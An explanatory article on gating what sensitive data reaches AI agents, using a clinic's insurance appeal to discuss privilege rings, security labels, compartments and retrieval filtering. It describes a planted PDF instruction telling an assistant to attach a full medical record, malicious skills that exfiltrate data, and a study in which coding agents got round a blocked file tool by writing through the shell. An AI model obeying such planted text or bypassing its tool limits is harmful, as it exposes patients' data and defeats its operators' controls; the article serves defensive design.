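# Context disclosure gating for AI agents: releasing sensitive information by privilege level

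## What it means to stage an agent's access to context

Context disclosure gating releases sensitive information to an AI agent in stages. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks for a person using tools, such as a file reader, a database query or an email account. The agent starts a task with little information. The gate, which is software outside the model, checks each further piece before it reaches the agent, and releases more sensitive material only when the agent moves to a higher level of privilege. These levels are called rings. Ring 3 is the least privileged, and ring 0 is reserved for the gate, so no agent ever runs there.

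"Context disclosure gating" is not an established term. Its parts appear under other headings, mainly access control, information-flow control, agent software and privacy research. Some of these parts have been used for decades, but evidence that they work individually does not show that they work together.

A receptionist at a medical clinic asks an agent why an insurer refused a patient's claim and has it write to the insurer about the refusal. The clinic labels each item of data by sensitivity. Opening hours and appointments are Routine, the patient's bill is Confidential, and the doctor's clinical note is Restricted. The reason for the refusal is probably in the bill, perhaps a treatment code that the policy does not cover, but it might also depend on one sentence of the clinical note. The rest of the note is irrelevant to the claim and could mention a pregnancy or a history of depression.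 An agent that reads everything could do this job well, but it could also disclose those details in its letter to the insurer.

### How a harness assembles context

A language model receives text, computes a continuation and stops. Apart from what it learned in training, its only information about a task is in that text. The text is called its context, and it includes instructions, messages, retrieved documents, tool results and stored memory. The harness is the ordinary software that assembles the context and carries out the model's tool calls.

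OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle for Codex, the company's family of programming agents. The harness adds the user's request to a prepared prompt and queries the model. The model often responds by requesting a tool. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* explains that the harness then runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, sometimes dozens of times before the user sees an answer. Vaughan (2026), in *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail to the Code Level*, lists the prompt's parts in order: a system message with general rules, the tool descriptions, the developer's instructions, and the full conversation history, including all tool results.

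In the clinic, the context starts with the receptionist's question. The model then requests the claim record, the bill and the clinical note in turn, and the harness appends each one to the context. By the fourth query, the context holds all of them, whether or not the note was needed.

This arrangement gives a defender a definite place to put a check, because the harness "regulates what enters the agent's perceptual field" (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026, *Externalization in LLM Agents*). But the history goes back to the model at every step, so a note that entered once is present at each later query until the harness removes or condenses it. Harnesses condense old material to save space, and a summary can still mention the patient's depression.

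### Why a model cannot reliably keep a secret

Instructing a model never to reveal clinical details is weak protection because of the way models produce text, even though they often obey the instruction.

A conventional program can read a database field and never print it, and a reviewer can confirm this from the code. A language model has no such separation because it computes each word of its output from its whole context, including both the clinical note and the instruction to withhold it. The instruction makes disclosure less likely but not impossible, and the risk grows with repeated attempts. As an illustration, if each attempt had a one in a hundred chance of success and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one disclosure in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and a person who can see which wording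 nearly worked will usually succeed more often than this calculation predicts.

An agent can also leak the note without quoting it. It might paraphrase the note, put the diagnosis into a web search, or tell the insurer that it "cannot discuss the patient's psychiatric treatment", which follows the instruction literally but reveals that the patient had such treatment. Every route by which information leaves an agent counts as egress, including messages, tool arguments, files, logs and web requests, and a filter that looks for the note's exact words will miss much of what goes out. The basic argument for controlling what goes in is that a model cannot leak a note it never received.

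### Prompt injection

The same mixing of text creates a second weakness, which is vulnerability to prompt injection: text planted in material the agent reads so that the agent will follow it as an instruction. Suppose the refusal letter arrives as a PDF, and somebody has added a line in small white type telling any automated assistant to attach the patient's complete medical record to its reply. The receptionist doesn't notice the line, but the harness extracts the PDF's text and appends it to the context, so the planted line appears alongside the receptionist's request.

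Harnesses usually mark which passages came from the user and which from a tool, and developers train models to respect the difference. But the model interprets these marks as part of its input, so they influence how it handles the planted sentence without forcing it to treat that sentence only as data.

A misled agent can disclose only what it has read or can still obtain, so a small context limits the damage. But the agent may also ask for more information and give a plausible reason. Because the model may already have read the planted line, something other than the model must decide whether to release the clinical note.

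### Progressive disclosure: staging to save space

Agent builders already release context in stages, mostly for reasons other than secrecy. Thoughtworks' *Progressive context disclosure* (2026) describes the technique as a light discovery phase, after which detailed information enters the context "only when it becomes relevant".

A well-documented version is the skill, a folder of instructions, scripts and other resources that equips an agent for one kind of work. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) sets out three levels of detail:

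- At startup, the harness places the name and short description of every installed skill in the system prompt.
- If Claude, Anthropic's model, judges a skill relevant to the task, it reads the skill's main instruction file.
- That file may point to supporting files, which Claude opens only if it needs them.

Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF documents. The context at first holds the system prompt, the list of skills and the user's message. Claude then reads the main PDF instructions, followed by a separate file on filling in forms, which it opens only for that kind of task. Claude can also run the skill's script for extracting form fields without loading the script or the PDF into context. This is useful when a document is sensitive, because software can work on it without the model reading it.

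The purpose of staging is to use context sparingly. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* gives the aim as "to protect the context window and make skills composable"; the context window is the limited space for text. Thoughtworks wants to keep the context lean and to prevent "context rot", a decline in performance as material accumulates. Zhou and colleagues similarly argue in their review that more context does not reliably produce better work and that detailed instructions can become noise.

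Progressive disclosure is a weak security measure because the model itself decides what to load. An unopened file is still on the disk, and the agent can open it whenever it seems relevant, even if planted text made it seem so. Staging can also bring hostile text into the context. Anthropic warns that a malicious skill may "direct Claude to exfiltrate data", and advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit the rest. According to Zhou and colleagues, large studies of public skill collections report substantial rates of vulnerabilities, including prompt injection and data exfiltration.

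### Rings and need-to-know: staging to protect

Protection rings come from operating systems, which adopted staged access to protect programs and data. The designers of Multics, a computer system developed at MIT that many users shared at once, had to let users share programs and data without giving every program access to everything. Schroeder and Saltzer describe their solution in *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings* (1972) as a nested series of access rights, in which the rights of a higher-numbered ring are a subset of the rights of any lower-numbered ring. Multics had eight rings, numbered 0 to 7. The core of the operating system ran in ring 0, the rest of it in ring 1, and ordinary user programs in ring 4. Users could run a borrowed program they did not trust in ring 5, where it could reach only what they had opened to it.

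A program could move to a less privileged ring at any time, since the move could only reduce its access. To move to a more privileged ring, it had to enter at one of a few fixed locations, called gates, where the inner ring's code took control. Schroeder and Saltzer give an example close to the clinic's problem, in which one user wants to let another consult a sensitive file, but only through a program that audits each reference to it. The second user's process has access to the file only while that program is running.

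Multics also dealt with a relative of prompt injection, in which a malicious caller passes arguments that could trick a more privileged procedure into reading something the caller could not read directly. The hardware kept track of the least privileged ring that could have influenced the address, and checked the access against that ring's rights. A similar rule for agents would grant or refuse a request for the clinical note based on the least trusted text that could have prompted it, which in the clinic might be the insurer's PDF.

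In 1974 Saltzer published a list of design principles drawn from Multics, which he and Schroeder expanded into a tutorial the following year (*Security Design Principles*, 2012). In that tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), they state the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They cite the military need-to-know rule as an example, under which an officer with clearance is still not entitled to a document that the officer's work does not require. They also recommend that a system refuse access by default and grant it only on explicit permission. If the designer forgets a case, the system then tends to refuse access, which somebody will notice, whereas an unintended grant can go unnoticed for a long time.

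The comparison with agents has limits that affect the design. A Multics program lost its access when it left an inner ring, but an agent that returns to ring 3 still has the clinical note in its context. A Multics gate also handed control to code written for the inner ring, whereas an agent with raised privileges is the same model with the same possibly poisoned letter in its context. This is why ring 0 stays with the gate. Nested rights also make no provision for "mutually suspicious programs", neither of which should see the other's data, as Schroeder and Saltzer acknowledge. A clinic that wants to keep billing staff out of clinical records and clinicians out of billing therefore needs compartments, which are subject areas that require their own permission whatever the ring.

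### From "relevant" to "permitted and needed"

A gate for agents combines the staged loading of progressive disclosure with the release rule of access control. It adds a sensitive item to the context when the agent is permitted to have it and the task needs it, whereas a skill only has to be relevant.

In the clinic example, the clinical note is highly relevant to the refused claim because it concerns the same patient and visit, and a search tool would rank it near the top. But if the bill already explains the refusal, the task does not need the note. Similarly, the receptionist is allowed to see the whole appointment book, but the letter does not need other patients' appointments, so they should stay out of the context. The hard case is an item that the task needs but the agent is not allowed to read. If the refusal does depend on one sentence of the note, the clinic could briefly raise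 the agent's ring, supply a less revealing version of that sentence, or have a clinician deal with the matter.

Software can work out permission from labels and a record of who may read what, but need is a judgement. The agent is often best placed to identify what its task lacks, but planted text may have misled it. Saltzer and Schroeder use the term "prescript" for a rule that a person must follow before gaining access, which is meant to introduce "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access". Similarly, the agent can state why it is requesting the note, and the gate or a member of staff decides whether the reason is good enough. The decision also belongs in the harness because Zhou and colleagues describe permissions as rules that the harness enforces while the agent runs, rather than sentences in a prompt that the model is supposed to follow.

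Errors in gating also do more harm than errors in progressive disclosure, which waste some space or leave the agent without some guidance. A faulty gate can expose a patient's history or stop the receptionist from getting the letter written, and a gate strict enough to prevent the exposure will sometimes block the letter. The short descriptions that progressive disclosure relies on can also reveal sensitive information. For example, a line in the agent's starting context that reads "referral to oncology, 3 March" discloses the important part before anyone opens the file.

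### Three adversaries

A user may ask for more than they should see. The receptionist, or a stranger at an unattended desk, might ask for the full clinical note out of curiosity, or ask a dozen small questions whose answers together amount to the note. The danger grows when the agent has wider access than the person using it, because that person can use the agent to get around their own limits. A gate has to consider the user's clearance (the most sensitive label, and the compartments, that the user may read) as well as the agent's.

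**A third party who plants text** doesn't need an account at the clinic, only a way to put text where the agent will read it, such as in a refusal letter, a patient's email, or a skill downloaded from a public collection. The receptionist is honest and the task is legitimate, so checking the user's identity doesn't reveal the attack.

**An agent can overshare by mistake, without any attack.** The receptionist asks for a persuasive letter to the insurer. The agent has properly obtained the clinical note in order to quote one sentence, but it attaches the whole note as supporting evidence. The agent was allowed to read the note, and the insurer is allowed to receive some of its contents, so only a check that compares what the outgoing letter discloses with what the insurer needs would catch the mistake.

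## Setting the rings: who may read what

An agent in a common harness starts with no privilege rings. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked in current agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They judged that 11 had carried over with essentially the same behaviour and that 65, including privilege rings, were missing. Whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the person who started the agent, which they liken to running at ring 0. On a receptionist's computer, such an agent can open every file the receptionist can.

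Most of these verdicts are based on documentation and design, but Li and colleagues also tested 25 of the mechanisms on three coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the working folder, but in all five runs with a real model the agent wrote the file through the shell, the program that runs typed commands. In all 45 runs that tested sub-agents, a sub-agent could write outside the folder exactly when its parent could. By default, Codex CLI runs in a sandbox, which blocks its access to parts of the machine, and Claude Code asks for approval. These defaults narrow the agent's authority as a whole but leave it with a single level of privilege inside.

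A gate in the clinic's record-search tool would protect little if the agent could also open a shell and query the database with the receptionist's password. Before setting any rings, the clinic has to run the agent under a separate account that has no direct access to the records, so that every read passes through the gate.

### Microsoft's four rings

Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), a draft dated 17 May and published as part of its Agent Governance Toolkit, requires exactly four rings. It assigns agents to them by a trust score between 0 and 1, which combines an agent's reputation with environmental factors. An agent with a score of 0.80 runs in ring 2, and one with 0.40 runs in ring 3. An agent with 0.97 runs in ring 1 if it has "consensus", which the specification treats as a yes-or-no input, and in ring 2 otherwise. Agents without a score start in ring 3. No score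 is high enough for ring 0, where a human engineer must vouch for every operation.

Each ring carries default rights over the machine:

| Ring | Trust score | Network | Files | Starting other programs | Tools at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 0.95, with consensus | Any destination | All | Yes | 16 |
| 2 | Above 0.60 | Listed destinations | The agent's own folders and any paths granted to it | Yes | 8 |
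| 3 | Anything else | None | None | No | 2 |

Actions have rings too. Administrative actions require ring 0. Among other actions, irreversible changes require ring 1, changes that are at least partly reversible require ring 2, and read-only actions require ring 3. The enforcer compares the agent's ring with the required ring and refuses the action if the agent has too little privilege.

### The right to act and the right to read

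In the clinic, sending the letter to the insurer would require ring 1, because it can't be undone. Moving an appointment would require ring 2. Looking up the opening hours and reading any patient's psychiatric history would both require ring 3.

The enforcer cannot distinguish these two reads because the description of an action has no field for the sensitivity of the data. The description records whether the action is read-only, whether it is administrative, and how to undo it. Ring 3 denies an agent direct use of files and the network, but the specification always allows tool calls. A tool call that fetches a record from the clinic's database counts as read-only. At ring 3's default rate limit of five requests a second, an agent could still collect 18,000 records an hour if each request returned one.

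Reversibility is a poor test of disclosure, because the clinic cannot make an insurer forget a diagnosis. The test is sensible for damage to data, since reading a database leaves it unchanged.

If the clinic tried to repair the scheme by reserving clinical notes for ring 1, an agent raised to that ring to read a note would also gain access to the whole file system and every network destination. Ring 2 restricts network access only if somebody fills in its list of permitted destinations, because an empty list permits them all. The agent's network access would therefore widen at the same point as its access to secrets. The trust score does not solve the problem either. A high score is evidence that an agent has behaved well, but a well-behaved agent may not need a clinical note for its current task.

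None of this makes the rings unsuitable for Microsoft's purpose. Microsoft's *ADR 0002* (2026), which records the decision to use rings, describes them as a small set of privilege levels that correspond to "blast radius", the amount of harm an agent could do while it runs. It acknowledges that rings are coarse and leaves detailed authorization to capability policies, scopes and approval workflows layered on top.

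GitLab, a platform for software projects, makes a similar distinction in *Agent tool governance*, a beta feature that sorts tools into read, write and delete. By default, an agent can use read tools without asking, but a person must approve each write or deletion. An administrator can require approval for a particular read tool or hide it from the agent. But the categories don't depend on what a tool returns, so fetching a public help page and fetching a confidential report of a security flaw both count as "read".

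The right to act and the right to read therefore need separate scales. In the clinic's design, the ring number sets only the most sensitive label the agent may read at that moment: Routine in ring 3, Confidential in ring 2 and Restricted in ring 1. A separate list sets which actions the agent may take and where it may send information. That list can get shorter in more privileged rings, so an agent that reads clinical notes in ring 1 might have no network access.

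### Levels, compartments and the Bell-LaPadula rules

In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed the best-known rules for the right to read and applied them to Multics. Logrippo (2025) notes in *Security theory for data flow and access control* that their model rests on the theory of partial orders. A partial order ranks some pairs of things and leaves others unranked, as an organisation chart ranks a manager above her own staff but not above another manager's.

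The model's first rule, "no read up", lets a reader open a document only if the reader's clearance is at least as high as the document's label. Its second rule, "no write down", lets a writer write only to a place whose label is at least as high as the writer's own. Without the second rule, a program allowed to read a secret could copy it somewhere less protected. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol for agent systems, uses the same two rules and gives each label a level and a set of categories, such as finance or medical.

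These categories do the work of compartments. A label then has two parts, a level ℓ and a set of compartments C, and the phrase "at least as high" needs a definition that covers both. Metere (2026), in *enclawed*, a security framework for AI assistants, gives the usual one. Label *a* dominates label *b* if and only if

ℓ<sub>a</sub> ≥ ℓ<sub>b</sub> and C<sub>b</sub> ⊆ C<sub>a</sub>

The symbol ⊆ means that every compartment in C<sub>b</sub> also belongs to C<sub>a</sub>. An agent may read an item when its clearance dominates the item's label, and it may write to a destination when the destination's label dominates its own. If the agent combines two items, the result takes the higher of the two levels and all the compartments of both.

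Many pairs of labels have no ranking under this definition. For example, neither Restricted with the billing compartment nor Confidential with the clinical compartment dominates the other, although Restricted is the higher level. Nested rings cannot express this. With three levels and two compartments, the clinic has 3 × 2<sup>2</sup> = 12 possible labels, too many for three ring numbers to represent. The gate has to store the compartments separately from the ring.

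Writing causes more trouble, because "no write down" forbids an agent that holds a Restricted note to write to the insurer at all, since the letter is less protected than the note. A clinic that applied the rule without exception could never appeal a claim on clinical grounds, so it needs a controlled way to declassify information. The rule also gives a reason to start every agent in ring 3, even when its clearance would allow more access, because an agent working below its clearance can write to more places. The gate then gives the agent more access, up to its clearance, only when a task requires it.

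Bell-LaPadula also permits writing up. An agent that has read nothing sensitive may add text to a clinical file that it cannot open, which exposes no secret but could let an attacker's planted text into the medical record. Kenneth Biba's companion model, published in 1977, reverses the two rules to protect data integrity. A clinic worried about prompt injection needs labels for both trustworthiness and secrecy, because one does not determine the other. The insurer's PDF is untrusted and only mildly sensitive, while the doctor's note is trusted and very sensitive.

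### Whose clearance counts

An agent usually serves several people, and its own clearance has to cover the most demanding of them. To stop the others from using the agent to get around their own limits, the gate should use the lower of the agent's clearance and the user's. With compartments, "lower" means the lower of the two levels together with the compartments that both hold:

effective clearance = (min(ℓ<sub>agent</sub>, ℓ<sub>user</sub>), C<sub>agent</sub> ∩ C<sub>user</sub>)

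The combined clearance can be less than either clearance alone. Suppose an agent that checks treatment codes may read Confidential data in billing and clinical, and a billing manager may read Restricted data in billing. Together they may read Confidential billing data.

GitLab enforces a rule of this kind through a "composite identity", which links the agent's account to the person giving the instructions. The platform denies access unless both have it (GitLab, 2025), so an agent with access to a project cannot open it for a person who lacks access. GitLab's *Composite identity* mentions an exception for scheduled automations, which run with no human user. A clinic that runs an agent overnight to chase unpaid claims would also have no user whose clearance could be checked. The clinic should therefore give that job its own narrow clearance and make a named member of staff responsible for it.

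The same reasoning applies when an agent delegates work to sub-agents. *Bounded Agents* (2026) combines two sets of rights by keeping only the resources, actions and data classifications that appear in both, along with every prohibition from either, so access can never grow as work passes down a chain of agents. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), a grant to a sub-agent may narrow the parent's purpose, labels, operations and destinations but never widen them, and a depth limit caps the length of the chain. In its example, an agent that summarises confidential contracts can pass the formatting to a helper, but the system refuses if the agent tries to let the helper send to an outside web address. By contrast, the three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested passed their full permissions to sub-agents.

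The drawback of this clearance rule is that when the refused claim actually depends on a sentence in the clinical note, raising the agent's ring does not help, because the receptionist's own clearance still excludes the note.

### The clinic's labels worked through

Suppose the clinic's agent has a clearance of its own that covers everything: Restricted, with both billing and clinical. Its effective clearance is then simply that of the person it is working for. The receptionist is cleared for Confidential data in billing, the billing manager for Restricted data in billing, and the doctor for Restricted data in clinical. The agent could read the following items once the gate had raised it to the right ring:

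| Item | Level | Compartments | For the receptionist | For the billing manager | For the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours, appointments | Routine | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patient's bill | Confidential | Billing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Debt-collection file | Restricted | Billing | No | Yes | No |
| Clinical note | Restricted | Clinical | No | No | Yes |
| Appeal quoting the bill and the note | Restricted | Billing, clinical | No | No | No |

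The billing manager and the clinical note are both at Restricted, so a check on level alone would let her agent read the note. The compartment test blocks this because the note belongs to the clinical compartment, which her clearance does not include. She needs Restricted access to handle debts and disputes, but that work gives her no reason to read about a patient's depression. Without compartments, the clinic would have to either keep her out of the debt files or open every patient's medical history to her.

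Nobody in the table can read the finished appeal, because it combines the bill and the note and so contains information from two compartments that the clinic has so far kept apart. Somebody has to be able to check it before it is sent, so the clinic must either clear one person, perhaps the medical director, for both compartments or first release the relevant sentence from the clinical compartment. It is better to find such rows while drafting the table than when the first appeal is due.

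A "yes" in the table also grants too much access. The doctor's clearance lets her read the notes of every patient at the clinic, including those she has never treated. The gate can narrow this by limiting each request to the patient she is currently treating. A clinic could instead make every patient a compartment, which gives the same protection, but staff would have to maintain thousands of compartments.

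### Agent systems that use mandatory labels

Labels like these are part of mandatory access control, in which the system sets rules that neither users nor programs can override. Two agent systems from 2026 use it in quite different ways.

Metere built enclawed on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that connects language models to chat services and other tools. He chose Bell-LaPadula as its main model because disclosure is the chief risk in regulated industries and because the dominance check is simple enough to verify formally. Organisations can define their own levels or use a preset. The healthcare preset runs from public and internal through protected health information and sensitive health information to embargoed research. It shows again why levels need compartments. Without them, the dominance formula would let a researcher cleared for embargoed trial data read every patient's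 sensitive record.

Metere reports that all 356 tests of the framework pass, 95 of them written as attacks. He wrote the tests himself, and they show that the code does what he intended. They do not measure how often a working agent leaks data or fails to complete its task. One defect they exposed allowed code to add a compartment to a label after the system had created it. In a clearance, this would let the code grant itself access. Metere fixed the defect by making the lists of compartments unchangeable. The framework also assumes a single user with the organisation's highest clearance and has no way to establish who that user is. Metere did not test the clinic's problem, in which a receptionist and a doctor share one agent.

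*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that labels tools, agents and document databases instead of individual records. A tool's labels state whether it reads, writes or executes, how serious its effects are, whether its output is trustworthy, and whether that output is general or personal. SEAgent keeps a graph of data flows during a task and checks it against a set of policies. One policy blocks the email tool if the agent has already used a tool that returns personal, highly sensitive data.

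Ji and colleagues report strong protection. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, attacks succeeded 39.14 per cent of the time against an undefended agent and never against SEAgent. None succeeded against SEAgent on a second benchmark, InjecAgent, either. Both tests used labels that people had checked and policies written for the types of attack under test, so the zeros are best-case results. Usefulness fell somewhat. In one version of a tool-use test, average correctness dropped from 72.97 to 68.29 per cent, and from 74.39 to 50 per cent on tasks that needed two tools.

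SEAgent protects less against disclosure than those results suggest. It lets the agent read the sensitive record, then tries to block what the agent does next. The clinic's bill and its clinical note would both count as "personal", with no compartments to separate them. The system also allows any flow that no policy matches, the reverse of the default Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. If an agent mistakenly put a clinical note into an outside web form, with no attacker involved, none of the four policies in the evaluation would match, so the system would allow it. Ji and colleagues do not claim that the four are exhaustive, and an operator can add more.

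Enclawed has the label order that a reading gate needs but no results with a live agent. SEAgent has such results, but its labels are coarser and mainly control actions.

### Who assigns the labels

A gate is only as accurate as its labels. Ji and colleagues recommend that developers or service providers assign them, since they know what each tool returns. The researchers often lacked that knowledge for their own tests, so they had a language model propose the labels and people correct them. In a clinic, the people responsible for each kind of record are better placed to label it than the software supplier. The practice manager can label the billing tables, and the senior doctor can label the clinical ones. The records system can then apply those labels to every new entry according to where it was created.

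Labelling records by source takes little effort and is consistent, but some records contain information more sensitive than their label suggests. A bill carries treatment codes, and a code for chemotherapy reveals the diagnosis as surely as the note does. An appointment labelled Routine becomes sensitive when someone types "referral to oncology" into it. The clinic can split such records into separately labelled fields, so that the agent sees the time of an appointment without the reason for it. Free text is hard to split this way, so a cautious clinic will give a whole free-text field the label of the most sensitive thing staff are likely to write there.

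As with permissions, staff will notice a label that is too high but probably not one that is too low, because the log records the resulting read as permitted. Unlabelled items should therefore start at Restricted with every compartment, and the clinic should check samples of its data, especially items with low labels.

A label can also be right for one purpose and wrong for another. Ji and colleagues recorded two false alarms, both when an agent consulted Wikipedia, which they had labelled untrustworthy, and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. They suggest that a real deployment could label Wikipedia as trusted. That would remove the false alarms, but because anyone can edit Wikipedia, it would also let an instruction planted there reach the tool that writes health records. A narrower fix would be to have a person approve the write when it follows an untrusted source.

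The agent should not set the labels on what it reads. An attacker can easily plant a sentence such as "this document is approved for public release", and a model that assigns labels while reading the document could be influenced by it. A model can propose labels in advance if a person approves them. A clinic could also safely let software raise a label automatically, as long as only a human can lower it.

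Careful labelling in advance still leaves many cases undecided. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sits outside the virtual machine in which an agent runs. The operator's policy specifies trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations that may receive that data. When the monitor refused every case the policy left undecided, the agent completed only 42.7 per cent of the harmless tasks in AgentDojo. When a language model decided those cases instead, the agent completed 85.1 per cent, about the same as an undefended agent, and attacks succeeded 2.7 per cent of the time, compared with 47.0 per cent with no defence. The study covers an agent's effects on files and networks and excludes harm done by the text of its replies, but the figures suggest how much legitimate work a strict policy can block if nobody is available to decide the remaining cases. A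 clinic should expect a steady stream of requests that its labels do not settle, and should decide in advance who will answer them.

### Minimum-necessary rules in law

Clinics in many countries have a legal duty to limit access, whether or not they use an agent. In the United States, the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires a clinic to make reasonable efforts to limit health information to the minimum necessary for the purpose. The clinic must identify which classes of staff need access, which categories of information they need and on what conditions, which is close to a specification for the clearance table. The rule covers the bill as well as the clinical note, because information about payment for a person's care is also health information.

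The rule is stricter about entire medical records, which a clinic may disclose only if it can specifically justify the whole record as reasonably necessary. Without that justification, an agent that attached the full record to strengthen an insurance appeal would put the clinic in breach. In some circumstances, the clinic may treat the insurer's request as the minimum necessary, if relying on it is reasonable.

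European law has a similar but more general rule. The General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing, and requires organisations to build that limit into their default settings. Neither law prescribes rings or labels, and software alone cannot make an organisation compliant. Metere links enclawed's access check to a HIPAA security requirement but states that the framework is not a certification and that the organisation using it remains responsible.

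Both laws tie necessity to a purpose, which a clearance table leaves out. HIPAA exempts disclosures to another healthcare provider for treatment from the minimum-necessary standard, but not disclosures for payment. A doctor's agent may therefore send the full clinical note to a specialist who is taking over the patient's care, but may send the insurer only what the claim requires, even though the doctor's clearance is the same in both cases. To treat them differently, the gate needs a record of each request's purpose, such as the purpose field in *DelegateGuard*'s grants. That purpose has to come from the doctor or the clinic's task system, because an agent misled by planted text could state a false one.

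## Filtering context before it reaches the model

A clearance table protects the clinic only if software consults it whenever something is about to enter the agent's context. That includes stored memories and tool descriptions as well as documents. When the receptionist asks about a refused claim, the gate works in this order:

1. The clinic's login system identifies the receptionist, and its task system supplies the task and the patient. Neither comes from the conversation.
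2. The gate computes the effective clearance and lowers it, if necessary, to the limit of the agent's current ring. In ring 2, the result is Confidential with the billing compartment.
3. The gate lists every document, memory and tool whose label this clearance dominates, leaving out the records of other patients.
4. A search ranks the items on that list by relevance to the question.
5. The gate fetches the text of the best few, checks their labels again in case someone has changed them, and passes them to the harness.

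The wording of the question affects only the ranking, so a persuasive request draws on the same permitted items as a blunt one.

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate of this kind for document retrieval. It decides from six inputs: the requester's role, the setting in which that role applies, the people assigned to the requester, and the document's permitted roles, sensitivity and subject. It reads neither the document nor the request. The researchers tested it on an invented clinic with 105 documents and 24 people, which gives 2,520 possible reads. The gate allowed 259 and refused 2,261, exactly as the written policy required. This confirms only that the code follows the policy. In 367 of the refusals, the person had a suitable role but was not assigned to the subject of the record, so a check on role alone would have allowed the read.

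Memories need labels as much as documents do. Suppose the agent learned that a doctor likes short letters while helping her with a clinical note. If the harness gives everything from that session the note's label, the agent can't use her preference in ring 3. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, propose labelling each memory by the passages that support it and returning only the memories that the agent's clearance covers. They argue for this design without measuring it, and they acknowledge that an attacker could write text that blurs the boundaries between passages and so distorts the labels.

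Linked records need an authorization check at every link. For example, a bill may point to a visit, and the visit to a clinical note. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a defence, Retrieval Pivot, that checks authorization at each link instead of only at the start.

### Why ranking comes after filtering

Many retrieval systems search everything first and then discard what the user may not see. Suppose the clinic's search returns the four most relevant items, and the receptionist's question produces this ranking:

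| Rank | Item | May the receptionist read it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clinical note, 3 March | No |
| 2 | Psychiatric referral | No |
| 3 | Patient's bill | Yes |
| 4 | Clinical note, 10 March | No |
| 5 | Insurer's refusal letter | Yes |
| 6 | Guide to treatment codes | Yes |

If the system ranks before it filters, it takes the top four documents, filters out three and gives the agent only the bill. The agent doesn't receive the refusal letter, which probably states the reason, because the letter ranked fifth. If the system filters first, the agent receives the bill, the letter and the guide.

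The short result also reveals information. The search normally returns four items but returned only one, so three hidden documents must match the question closely. The receptionist could repeat the search with "pregnancy" or "chemotherapy" and watch how many results disappear. Filtering before the search removes this signal if the relevance scores are also computed without the hidden documents. Thornton and colleagues run the search first, then use the gate to check each document identifier it returns. This is equivalent to filtering first only if the search doesn't cut its list to the best few results before the gate checks them, and they did not measure what this order might reveal.

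Retrieving extra items before filtering can replace results that the filter removes, but it requires more computation. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) examines this problem in vector databases, which store text as lists of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. When all users share one index, most of the computation goes to items the user cannot access, and the search misses relevant permitted items unless it retrieves many more than it needs. A separate index for each role avoids this but duplicates items that roles share. Searching everything and filtering afterwards is more efficient when the user may read most of the collection, as a doctor might, but it does not prevent the leak.

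Filtering after retrieval also relies on the filter alone to keep forbidden text from the model, because the database has already returned it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates the approach "insufficient alone" for this reason. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, cites a study by Namboothiri in which filtering after retrieval exposed unauthorized material in 86.1 per cent of base queries. By contrast, the survey reports that permission checks inside the database engine eliminated leaks between customers sharing a system.

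The clinic can combine these methods, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* does in its worked example. It can store the label with each item and filter on it during the search, run a second filter on the results, and keep the clinical notes in a separate index. The main burden is maintenance, since a policy change may mean relabeling every stored passage.

### Keeping the gate out of the agent's reach

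A gate's code decides whether to release a clinical note before the note reaches the model. A sentence in the system prompt such as "show clinical notes only to doctors" is not a gate, because the model can apply it only to a note that is already in the context.

That code also has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. If the gate is a plug-in in a folder the agent can write to, a misled agent could edit the rules or switch the plug-in off. Zou and colleagues find a milder form of this weakness in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, whose policy engine runs in the same process as the agents it governs and so shares their memory. Hostile code in that process may be able to reach the policy engine too. The clinic should run its gate as a separate service, under an account the agent can't use, and keep the labels and staff assignments there too.

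Text that the gate permits can still contain malicious instructions. The insurer's PDF has a low sensitivity label and the receptionist is allowed to read it, so any instruction planted in it enters the context. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes the same objection to systems that only verify the user's identity before retrieval. But if the agent follows the planted instruction and asks for the clinical note, the gate still blocks the request.

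### Contextual integrity

Most of what the receptionist's agent is cleared to read has no bearing on the refused claim. To decide what the task needs, several agent designs draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information, so a fact can be proper to share in one setting but not in another. The theory describes a flow by five things: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which it is shared.

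When the clinic appeals, it sends the insurer a treatment code about the patient, on condition that the insurer uses it to settle the claim. It would be wrong for the clinic to send the same code to the patient's employer, or to send the insurer the psychiatric history instead of the code. A sensitivity label covers only the type of information, so it isn't enough to decide either case.

The theory describes flows but doesn't supply the rules for which ones are appropriate. Thornton and colleagues take those rules from a written policy. The next three systems have a model estimate them from the task.

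### AirGapAgent: choosing before the conversation starts

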